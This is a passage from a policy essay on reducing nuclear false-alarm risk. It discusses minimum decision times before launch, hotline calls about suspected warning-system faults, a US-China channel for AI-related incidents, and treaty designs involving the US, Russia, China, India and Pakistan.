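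A statement about decision time would be harder to confirm. States could make it more useful by specifying how long the interval lasts, when it starts and which checks must finish before a launch. They could also promise to tell each other before changing the rule. That promise would be difficult to enforce, but a state would visibly break it by making a public change without notice.

The dialogue announced in Shenzhen is a natural place for Washington, Moscow and Beijing to start. Before the summit, Heather Williams (2026) wrote in *Trilateral “Denuclearization”* that Washington should use such talks to prepare for three-way arms control and promote transparency. China has long kept the details of its nuclear forces secret and might refuse to publish a minimum decision time. It might instead agree to state that it will not launch on a warning from a single sensor or from AI alone, which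 would reveal less about its procedures.

Russia would probably welcome a format limited to nuclear states, given its objection to the UN resolution. It would also want the rule to take account of American missile defences. The United States announced a large expansion of those defences, now called Golden Dome, in January 2025. If Russian or Chinese planners think the defences could stop the few of their missiles that survive an American first strike, they will see waiting as more dangerous.

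India and Pakistan could make a joint statement without the others. They have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every January since 1992, even after wars and crises, under an agreement not to attack those sites. But India also has to deter China, so it might refuse any limit that applied to Pakistan but not China. A statement about launches after a missile warning would avoid much of that problem because India already plans to retaliate only after an attack.

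### Calling about a suspected fault

Hotlines can help with some false alarms, but a simple denial is weak evidence. Suppose an alarm has survived enough checks to have a 50% chance of being real. A state that has not attacked will always deny attacking, and one that has might deny it nine times out of ten. A denial would then reduce the chance of an attack only from 50% to 47%.

A detail that the caller can check is worth more. Suppose the other state can give an explanation that matches the radar track in half of all false alarms, for instance by naming the site and time of a research launch. If an attacker could do the same only 1 time in 20, a match would reduce the estimated chance of attack to 9%. These numbers are invented. The method would not have helped much in June 1980, when there was no launch to explain.

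A state might also call to explain its own behaviour. If bomber crews started their engines because of a computer fault, as in June 1980, a quick message could stop another country from mistaking this for preparations to attack.

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, and if this could create a risk of nuclear war. A new procedure could add suspected software faults to that list. A standard message would include what the system had reported and when, what the forces had done in response, and when the next message would follow. It would not need to identify the software.

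States may be reluctant to admit a fault, since an adversary might try to exploit it. They could reduce this problem by sending the same short message whatever the cause and leaving any technical discussion for later. They could also test the line every month and record how long each side took to answer. Both would know the result because both would be on the call.

China and the United States took a step in this direction in September 2026, when they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The Chinese statement gave few details, so it is unclear whether the channel would cover a nuclear warning system or how quickly anyone would respond. In February 2023 China declined a call from the U.S. defence secretary after an American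 jet shot down a Chinese balloon. If calls on the new channel were also declined, it would be of little use during a missile's half-hour flight.

India and Pakistan have a hotline between senior military officers, but missile flights between them are so short that a call could rarely settle whether a warning is real before impact. A call could still prevent retaliation afterwards if one side admitted an accidental launch within minutes. When India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in 2022, it took almost two days to explain. A promise to report any accidental missile launch within, say, ten minutes would be easy to check and would serve both countries, because either could cause the next accident.

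### What a treaty could require

A treaty would be harder to abandon than a statement, but it is currently the least likely step. New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement, and Perry World House doubts that Cold War arms control can be adapted to three nuclear powers of similar standing. It thinks agreements covering both AI and nuclear weapons may have better prospects than agreements on either alone. In the Shenzhen declaration, the presidents mentioned nuclear risks but not AI, so the declaration does not yet support that hope.

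An American treaty also needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and senators would ask how the United States could know that Russia and China were waiting the agreed time. The current administration is already hostile to agreements it considers unverifiable. At a UN event in October 2026, Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, argued that the treaty banning nuclear tests cannot be verified to the strict standard it sets, according to the Arms Control Association. A minimum decision time would be harder to verify than a test ban, because underground explosions produce seismic waves, while a rushed decision produces nothing that foreign instruments can detect.

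Kimball would start with a freeze on the number of long-range missile launchers and bombers, which are easier to count. The United States and Russia each have fewer than 800, and China has about 550, including silos without missiles. Kimball thinks a freeze could improve relations enough for talks on other risks, including AI. A freeze would not directly affect decision time, and China would probably resist a limit that left it with fewer launchers than the other two.

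Another option is a treaty that requires only what other states can observe. Each party would have to publish its rule, hold a set number of observed exercises, answer the hotline within a few minutes and report on its tests to a group of experts. Kimball has proposed similar regular reports to a standing group of government experts. The wait would remain a political promise, so no state would have to accept inspectors in its command centre.

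Russia might accept such a treaty if it also covered British and French forces, which it has often wanted to include in arms control. China would probably object most to the observed exercises. India and Pakistan are unlikely to join a treaty written by the five recognised nuclear powers, but their existing agreements show that they can keep to modest obligations without inspectors.

In 2004, Mian and colleagues proposed a ban on early-warning systems in South Asia. It would have been easier to verify than a minimum decision time, because a large radar is much easier to detect than a hurried decision. India has since bought radars suitable for early warning, so India and Pakistan would now have to agree on how to use warnings that neither wants to give up.
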